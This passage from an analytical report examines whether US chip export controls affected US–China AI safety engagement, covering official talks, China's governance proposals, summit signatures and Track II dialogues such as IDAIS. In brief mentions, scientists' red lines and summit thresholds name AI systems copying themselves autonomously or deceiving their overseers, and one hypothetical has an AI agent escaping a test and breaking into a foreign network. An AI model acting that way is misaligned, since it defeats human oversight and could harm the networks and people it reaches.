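Washington therefore seems mainly responsible for the lapse, which makes 2025 a poor test of whether the chip controls made Beijing less willing to talk. The December 2024 rule and the H20 restriction of April 2025 may have had that effect, but if Washington wasn't offering talks, Beijing had no opportunity to refuse them. For the same reason, the absence of talks after the administration loosened the controls that summer is weak evidence about Beijing's willingness.

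### The restart in Beijing, May 2026

Both governments became more interested in AI talks after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Shortly before the Beijing summit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to open a channel to discuss AI. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

Four days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US government did not issue a matching statement at the time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* took this as an early sign that the two governments weren't equally prepared.

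Bessent said in interviews that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and could begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement included no agenda or timetable, so the two governments had so far promised only to meet.

Chips received much less attention than at Geneva. Greer, the US trade representative, said in one interview that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls", according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). A day earlier, he had told Bloomberg TV that the controls were "not a major topic", which suggests they did come up. Trivium concluded that easing the controls was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities.

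That may be true, but China also had less to protest. Washington had loosened the rules in January, and Beijing itself was keeping out the H200s that Washington had approved. The quiet in May therefore fits both the view that chip controls disrupt talks and the view that they matter little.

### Talks inside the trade negotiations, September 2026

The talks began later than Bessent had indicated. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that he would lead the American side at talks in September. They took place on the weekend of 19–20 September, more than two years after the Geneva talks and just before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of US–China trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*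 (2026).

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", much the same language the governments used in 2024. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks at least included frontier risk, though neither government has published a detailed account of what China said.

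China's negotiating team had changed substantially. Diplomats and technology officials had represented China in Geneva, but the team under Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks, was now in charge. After the May summit, Fudan University had expected such an arrangement to steer the AI talks towards trade issues, including export controls. It also saw an advantage in using the trade teams, which already met often and had a stable way of working together.

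The same officials now deal with both AI and chips. This arrangement could make the AI talks more frequent, and the officials can more easily trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other. But a dispute over a chip rule could also more easily delay work on AI safety.

### The September agreement

At the Washington summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American and Chinese texts match closely. The White House fact sheet quoted by Stan describes the dialogue as an exchange of views "on risks and benefits", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose. The next exchange is due "by November" according to the White House and "in November" according to Xinhua.

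The two governments' summaries differ mainly in the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The disagreement is minor, but it shows that one government's summary isn't reliable evidence of what both accepted.

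The incident channel is the more important commitment because outsiders could eventually learn whether it exists and whether anyone has used it. It therefore just reaches the third step of the scale. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. By mid-November, they still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

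These gaps could be dangerous in an emergency. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, an AI agent that escaped from a company's test and broke into a foreign network could look much like a state hacker, and a warning would help only if the government receiving it believed it.

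The two governments also described different agendas for the November exchange. Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but neither topic appeared in China's public summary. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a limit that would apply even if Beijing wanted a binding agreement.

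Alongside the AI agreements, the two sides promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The November remote access rule strained the new arrangements almost immediately, but Xi still met Trump three days later, and AI stayed on the agenda.

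Neither government has published a list of what the two presidents' "minimum guardrails" for AI cover. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but they did not discuss a specific definition. Until the governments name a test, a limit or a procedure, nobody can check whether they are following the guardrails.

The understanding on military AI is clearer, but the details come from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AsiaOne reported. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose its own target as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the broader version would rule out.

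Either version covers more activities than the Lima statement, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but may require less human oversight. At Lima the presidents promised human *control*, while Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*, which could mean little more than approving a machine's recommendation. In the Chinese readout, Xi spoke only in general terms about keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the summit that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

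Bessent saw no conflict between this agreement and the chip controls. He said competition would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview he praised the new limits on remote access and called for American laboratories to keep their lead. China did not publicly contradict him, but that doesn't show that it accepts his account of what Xi promised.

### The exchange promised for November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Brookings scheduled a public discussion of the next steps for 23 November (Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)), but its notice did not mention a completed round. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that a round had taken place. The governments may have met privately, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen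 as the exchange.

If the exchange was delayed, the chip rule is one possible reason. Slow preparation is another, since the governments had not announced a date by the time BIS released the rule. The trade side of the September agreements moved faster. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry said its agricultural working group would meet soon, according to Ng. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

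## China's global AI governance proposals and its part in international safety meetings

Chinese diplomats also discuss AI at the United Nations, at the international AI safety summits and, since July 2026, in a new organisation based in Shanghai. Nobody is negotiating over chips in these forums. In its proposals there, China has complained about access to technology since 2023 and has gradually paid more attention to severe risks. It has tended to sign general statements but not more specific ones. The chip controls influenced the wording of China's proposals, but they probably explain little of its choice of forums.

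### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The fourth of its eleven recommendations is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In the same recommendation, China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN phrase for sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority, and the US chip controls are the obvious example in AI.

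In its next recommendation, on safety, China proposes testing AI systems "based on AI risk levels" and asks developers to keep AI under human control. It doesn't make either conditional on an end to the coercive measures. But the Initiative doesn't specify which dangerous abilities to test for, or what a developer should do when a model fails.

BIS had released its second major chip rule the day before, as International Business Times pointed out at the time, but the Initiative was probably not China's reply. Xi spoke the morning after the rule was announced, which left hardly enough time to draft eleven recommendations and get the leadership to approve them. The forum ran on 17 and 18 October, according to Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, and foreign leaders would have needed more than a day's notice to gather in Beijing.

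The 2023 rule didn't stop China from calling for cooperation on AI risks the next day. The timing doesn't establish that the rule prompted the Initiative. Chinese officials could have sharpened one clause overnight, but they could also already object to the October 2022 controls, which had been in force for a year.

The Chinese foreign ministry's summary that day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), also gives little sign of a protest. It repeats China's objection to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development but leaves out the Initiative's sentence about coercive measures. If the ministry had wanted to answer the chip rule, it would probably have led with that sentence.

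### The UN resolution and the Action Plan

In March 2024, five months after the chip rule, the UN General Assembly adopted a US resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among its 123 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted China's own AI resolution by consensus and with US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

The Chinese resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is mostly about helping developing countries with training, infrastructure and technology. One paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, wording the United States apparently found unobjectionable. But on the day of the vote Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told reporters that American restrictions did not foster such an environment.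 He was criticizing a proposed US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and he called on Washington to lift its "sanctions". Fu also thanked the United States for its positive role in the resolution and said he hoped for closer cooperation on AI.

The resolution is good evidence that Beijing could protest against technology restrictions and cooperate with Washington in the same forum, but much weaker evidence of engagement on frontier risk. It excludes military AI, refers only in general terms to malicious use and inadequate safeguards, and does not mention biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control.

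Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, a few days after the White House released its own plan, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). China's complaint about access to technology is milder in this plan than it was in 2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The limit to "non-sensitive" resources implies that governments may keep some technology to themselves.

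The plan's section on safety is more detailed. China proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, emergency plans and shared information about threats. Elsewhere, the plan suggests that countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. These proposals could become specific commitments, but the plan sets no deadlines and still doesn't name any dangerous AI capabilities.

The complaint might have been softer because the US had decided that same month to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, although the stricter controls of December 2024 remained. China was also addressing developing countries that did not want to get involved in a dispute over chips, which could explain the tone too.

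### Xi's speech of July 2026

By July 2026, Xi was speaking more directly about AI risk. In the safety section of his Shanghai speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI to stay "always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Initiative had placed this complaint about restrictions in its recommendation on equal rights to develop AI.

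The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so discussing the two together is more natural in Chinese than in English. Still, Xi was telling his audience that American restrictions are part of the problem with AI security. This might discourage an American negotiator who wants to discuss safety without discussing chips.

Near the end, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically (DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*). But she found it unclear whether he was worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue its developers' intended aims. In Chinese AI policy, "control" can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

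Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks on AI, if they mentioned it at all. She thinks they treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and are changing their tone now that these models are near the frontier. If she is right, the chip controls could have delayed Chinese interest in frontier risk by slowing the models' development. She also thinks China needs to sound responsible to win customers and influence abroad, which may also explain the change in tone.

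In the speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres for six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. His promises were all about development, and he offered nothing as definite on frontier risk.

The closing statement China issued as conference chair is the most specific of these texts about frontier models. In Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), China warns that such models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and tells leading companies to build in guardrails and deploy the models safely. It also wants clear limits on what AI agents may decide. Anthropic had announced Mythos three months earlier, so a list of vulnerable infrastructure is not surprising. On access, China asks only for stable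 supply chains and fair competition between companies from all countries.

However, a chair's statement is the host's summary, and other governments do not sign it. Yao Xu, secretary-general of the Fudan centre that criticised the H200 licences, praised the statement for moving from principles "toward more concrete objects and stages". In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, Yao (2026) also repeated the complaint about access, warning that "deliberate technological barriers" would fracture supply chains and widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

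### What WAICO is for

Li had proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) along with the Action Plan. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 countries by August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and nearly all are in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

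Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. One of its purposes is an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, which is close to the wording Fu used against American restrictions two years earlier. Another is to address AI risks collectively. The members restrict WAICO to civilian AI, as they did with the UN resolution.

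Under WAICO's list of functions, members are supposed to match AI suppliers with customers, build technical skills, align their strategies and standards, encourage open-source software and support the UN. The list does not include testing frontier models or reporting accidents. The governing council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could add a safety programme later. As founded, WAICO is mostly a development organisation, and joining it does not count as AI safety engagement.

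Magliveras also doubts that WAICO will achieve much soon. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with three members while the other signatories decide whether to ratify. Its rules favour consensus but allow a two-thirds vote of those present if consensus fails.

### Where China signed and where it did not

The table shows China's part in the main international meetings on AI risk up to February 2025, with two on military AI, and how recently the United States had tightened its chip rules before each one.

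| Meeting | What China did | Time since the last tightening |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI, February 2023 | Endorsed a "call to action" | Four months |
| Bletchley, AI safety, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Two weeks |
| Seoul, AI safety, May 2024 | Attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement | Seven months |
| Seoul, military AI, September 2024 | Declined to endorse a "blueprint for action" | 11 months |
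| Paris, AI summit, February 2025 | Signed the closing statement | One month |

China signed at Bletchley and Paris soon after new US chip rules, but did not sign at the two Seoul meetings, when the latest rule was much older. If new controls made Beijing less willing to sign, the pattern should be the opposite. Five meetings are too few to prove much, but the content of the texts explains China's choices better than the timing of the chip rules does.

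Governments recognised in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, which is more explicit than anything in China's own Initiative of two weeks earlier. But the declaration did not require any government to do anything in particular. According to The Independent, ministers at Seoul agreed to work out when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards, for example by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or by deceiving its human overseers. That commitment would have moved China towards the third step of the scale, a specific agreement.

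The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) reported that Chinese representatives signed the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement. But China is not among the 27 countries named in the official text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The foundation may have been thinking partly of the business pledges, which Chinese companies could sign separately.

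China's involvement in talks on military AI followed the same course. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a modest, non-binding text at The Hague, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. The next year, the Dutch defence minister said the meetings were moving from "shared understanding" towards action, and China opted out of that year's blueprint.

China also had less say at the safety summits than other major AI powers. The organisers at Seoul used the Bletchley invitation list but invited China only to the ministers' session, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. At the leaders' session, governments agreed the Seoul Statement of Intent, which led to a network of government AI safety institutes. The statement appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry. China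 was not a founding member of the network, but this was hardly a boycott, because other governments made the plan in a meeting China could not attend.

By 2025 the meetings had changed, and whether a government signed a general statement at one was weaker evidence of its interest in frontier risk than it had been at Bletchley. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) recounts that the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at Paris, and that the network of safety institutes took "safety" out of its name in December. At the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the American delegation promoted American technology. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) quotes a White House adviser who wanted the world to use the American "AI stack", including its chips.

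In the week of the Paris summit, Chinese researchers launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies with direct government ties. China Focus cites a Carnegie study that calls the network a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute. The network gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, though not one that can speak for the government. Its official ties make some Western researchers wonder whether their Chinese colleagues are giving their own views. Those ties are useful for judging Beijing's attitude, because such a network could hardly exist against the government's wishes.

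China has been more comfortable at the UN. It supports both AI bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025: a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. In September 2025, China endorsed multilateral oversight of AI at the Security Council, while Kratsios, for the White House, rejected "centralized control and global governance". This support commits Beijing to little. Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding rules, and nobody is discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI.

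### Did the controls push China towards its own institutions?

Some observers treat WAICO as a response to American restrictions. In PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said it could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains. But Li proposed WAICO several months before Washington launched Pax Silica, so Pax Silica can't explain WAICO's origin.

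China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) connects the organisation instead to "intensifying US export controls" on chips and model weights. The timing of the chip controls again doesn't fit this explanation well. Washington reversed the H20 restriction in the month Li made his proposal, and loosened the H200 rule six months before the signing. A new international body takes longer to plan than a chip rule takes to change, so Chinese officials may have been reacting to the controls of 2022 to 2024 as a whole. If so, the later easing did not change their plans.

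There is more evidence that China would have wanted such institutions even without the chip controls. Basu traces its AI diplomacy to the 1990s, when Beijing disliked that the United States and private organisations largely ran the internet, and wanted governments in charge. In 2023 the foreign ministry presented the AI Initiative as part of the same effort as Xi's Global Development Initiative and Global Security Initiative, both of which he had launched before the chip controls of October 2022. China has also set up a World Data Organization in Beijing, though advanced chips are hardly the main grievance where data is concerned.

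UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was a guest at WAICO's launch, so the remark may have been mostly courtesy, but the texts show a continuous policy.

China also has commercial reasons for promoting its governance proposals. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that spreading Chinese standards makes it easier for Chinese companies to sell AI models abroad and raises costs for American ones. China would have that incentive even without US chip controls. America's retreat from international forums, which Basu describes, has also made China's diplomacy easier.

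Being left out of the leaders' sessions at Bletchley and Seoul may have influenced China more than the chip rules did, because it gave Beijing a reason to hold its own meetings regardless of which chips it could buy. The summit hosts and the US Commerce Department presumably shared some distrust of Beijing, but they made their decisions separately.

The controls clearly gave China an argument to use with other countries. Its complaint about technological monopolies appeals to governments that have no advanced chip industry and fear depending on Washington. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries for which the November 2026 rule requires licences for most advanced chips, are founding signatories of WAICO. They signed four months before the rule, so it can't have driven them to join, but it may make them more receptive to China's complaint.

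Developing countries have not had to choose a side. Indonesia and Kenya signed both the WAICO agreement and the Seoul statement on severe AI risks. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. The July signings made that judgement out of date, but Basu's observation that these countries deal with several powers at once still holds. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that she wouldn't believe WAICO was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries had signed.

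Beijing has not used WAICO as a reason to stop talking to Washington. On 28 September 2026, just after the Washington summit, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026).

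## What the records of unofficial dialogues show

By December 2026 the two governments had held only two known rounds of AI talks, but Chinese and American scientists, former officials and policy experts had kept meeting. Chinese scientists signed statements on frontier risk that go further than anything their government has agreed to, and kept signing them as the chip rules changed. It is hard to judge from those statements whether the controls reduced contact, because most of the published records do not cover chips.

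### What survives from a closed meeting

Most of these meetings are off the record, so the best evidence is usually a joint statement. It shows what the participants were willing to sign, but not what they argued about, because anything one side rejects is cut from the draft. If they disagreed about chips, the statement could look the same as if nobody had raised the subject.

Participants' accounts can describe the arguments, but they usually come from one side and from people who want the dialogue to continue. An agenda shows what the organisers planned. Published recommendations show what the experts wanted from their governments, but not whether any official read them.

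Meetings that were cancelled or never arranged usually leave no documents. This is a serious problem here because critics of the controls worry mostly about meetings that don't happen.

### The scientists' statements

The clearest statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from AI companies' labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the group's own account of the first four meetings.

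| Meeting | What the scientists asked for | Chip rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks from frontier AI | Tightened the same month |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that crosses "red lines", such as copying itself autonomously, deceiving its creators or helping to build weapons of mass destruction | Tightened five months earlier |
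| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements to prepare for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification | Tightened 11 months earlier |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, and red lines that outsiders can verify | H20 restricted in April, with a reversal in July |
| London, April 2026 | Testing and delayed release for models with dangerous cyber abilities, and stronger defences against biological misuse | Loosened three months earlier |

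In Beijing, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*). Their statement is blunter than any of China's own governance proposals.

Their requests also became more technical. At Ditchley, Zhang urged governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. A year later in Venice, the scientists were working on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). By the London meeting, they were recommending that developers filter dangerous biological knowledge out of open models' training data. They also wanted compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and early access to powerful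 models for people who defend computer networks.

The London statement also asks governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber abilities that would trigger testing and a delayed release, backed by law as well as voluntary promises. The scientists thought such delays especially important for open models, because nobody can recall one after publication. The Chinese scientists' signatures are significant because many of China's leading developers release their models openly.

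Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the whole London statement in Chinese and English, so Chinese readers got the same warnings and the same call for the United States and China to take particular responsibility. Near the end, the English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translation error rather than an attempt to soften the message.

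The scientists also met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but they do not name the officials and had little reason to report a lack of interest. The choice of hosts is better evidence that the government tolerated the meetings. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, co-hosted the first meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Shanghai AI Lab, also state-backed, co-hosted the second.

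Chinese participation in IDAIS grew after the first meeting. An unofficial copy of its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four signatories from organisations in mainland China at Ditchley, 13 in Beijing, 11 in Venice and 15 in Shanghai. Meetings in China are easier for them to attend, but that doesn't explain the increase from Ditchley to Venice. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also signed in Shanghai.

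The organisers' accounts of the five meetings don't mention the chip controls, and neither does the London statement. So Chinese participants discuss frontier risk in detail at meetings where chips don't appear to be on the agenda. This fits the argument that complaints about chips crowded out discussion of safety at the Geneva talks. But the difference in topics could also be due to who attended, since the scientists came to IDAIS because they already worried about these risks, while the diplomats were in Geneva to represent a government.

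It is also hard to tell whether the statements influenced officials. Bessent said the official talks aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which had also been the main concern of the London meeting a month earlier. But the announcement of Mythos alone could explain why both groups focused on that threat.

### Dialogues on military AI

Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, three years before the first countrywide chip controls. China Focus counts 12 rounds and says the series has continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration. Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting funding.

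The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with parallel American and Chinese definitions. The organisers published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary is useful because two governments can accept the same phrase but mean different things, as they might with "involving" humans in military decisions. Kahl also saw early common ground on nuclear weapons in this dialogue.

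Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments see that AI could cause an unintended escalation. That explanation comes from one of the organisers, but it fits the fact that the meetings continued through several rounds of chip rules.

The Chinese side gives a similar account. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, writes that unofficial dialogues have "continued quietly" despite growing tension, covering loss of control, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks. Xiao criticises Washington for treating AI policy as "technological containment", but gives no example of a dialogue that the chip controls stopped. As an opponent of the controls who takes part in such dialogues, Xiao would have had good reason to mention one.

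Another series met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* relies on two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an anonymous former senior official. The former official said the Chinese side at first preferred to discuss broad principles. The Americans used role-playing exercises to show why principles were not enough.

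In one exercise, an algorithm error caused one country's weapon to kill the other country's pilot. The participants quickly realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the two militaries had already worked extensively on safety standards. The group later drafted shared definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and guidelines for testing military AI and investigating accidents. It planned to address generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

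The discussions could be tense. At one meeting a Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level, and the astonished Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable. He asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

Both Americans spoke to DefenseScoop before they left for Thailand, so the article is good evidence of what they planned to discuss but not of what anyone agreed there. It quotes no Chinese participants and does not mention chip controls. The Americans had met Pentagon officials beforehand and expected to brief them afterwards, which gave the group a way to reach the US government. One participant said AI would probably not have been on the agenda at Woodside without such dialogues. That is plausible, but people who volunteer for unofficial diplomacy are likely to think it works.

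### A dialogue that discussed chips and AI safety together

The digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund is the most useful case for judging the effect of the chip controls. Its eighth round took place in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, when there were no official AI talks. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans. The Chinese delegation included Xiao and the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which had warned in 2023 that the controls would do enormous harm.

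In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), both delegations expected Washington to keep restricting the most advanced AI chips while allowing some weaker ones. They recommended permits for chips whose uses are unrelated to national security, a joint technical group to clarify the licensing criteria, and a procedure for removing companies from control lists. Chinese participants described China's rare earth export controls as a reciprocal response to the American chip rules.

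The same people also agreed on frontier risk, and asked the two governments to start AI safety talks focused on compatible testing methods and to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. They proposed that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control that would be "not subject to bilateral pressures". They did not make any of these proposals conditional on easier access to chips.

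An open disagreement about chips therefore didn't prevent these Chinese experts from discussing frontier risk and agreeing to specific proposals. But they wanted to protect a loss-of-control dialogue from "bilateral pressures", which suggests they thought disputes between the governments could disrupt it. They also described official contacts on the digital economy as "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained". Private experts can set a dispute aside more easily than officials who have been told to raise it.

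The American delegates also weren't typical of Washington. The eight included Paul Triolo, one of the best-known critics of the controls, and nobody from a leading AI developer, so their support for narrower controls is weak evidence of what the US government would accept. The published text isn't a set of minutes. It is dated October but refers to a TikTok agreement reached after the meeting, so someone must have revised it later.

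### Meetings in 2026

On 10 March 2026, two months before Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks, Safe AI Forum researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University. China Focus reports that they compared how the two countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination, but mentions no agreement and no discussion of chips. The same month, the forum's head, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Tsinghua for an AI safety seminar with Yao and others, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

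These visits are good evidence that Chinese universities did not wait for their government to resume talks. They show little about whether chip controls reduced engagement, because the US had already loosened the H200 rule in January.

Chinese officials took part more directly in a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026, the third in a series that began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) says that Chinese government agencies sent representatives and that the American side included the Asia Society. AI was on the agenda alongside political trust and trade, but MLex's summary covers only what the delegates were due to discuss, so it doesn't show whether they talked about frontier risk.

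Chinese experts have also sought such contacts with Europeans. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four meetings on AI and international security between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This suggests that Chinese interest in the subject goes beyond managing the dispute with Washington.

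### Visas, venues and the Entity List

The five IDAIS meetings, the meetings in Thailand and at Fudan, the October 2025 digital economy round and the August 2026 Track 1.5 dialogue all took place outside the United States. Visas are one possible reason. The digital economy delegates asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese chip and AI scholars to attend conferences and to avoid "unjustified visa denials", though they gave no figures. Visa rules are separate from chip rules, so allowing Nvidia to sell more chips would not help these scholars get visas.

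The IDAIS signatures are weak evidence that the Entity List affects participation. People from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Zhipu signed both 2024 statements. The United States put the two organisations on the list in early 2025, and nobody from either signed the Shanghai statement that July.

This is what one would expect if blacklisting makes people avoid contact, but two organisations are too few to establish that it does. Signatories from organisations that were not blacklisted also changed between meetings. ByteDance's head of research, for example, signed only in Beijing. The Shanghai meeting also had different local hosts, who may have invited people they knew.

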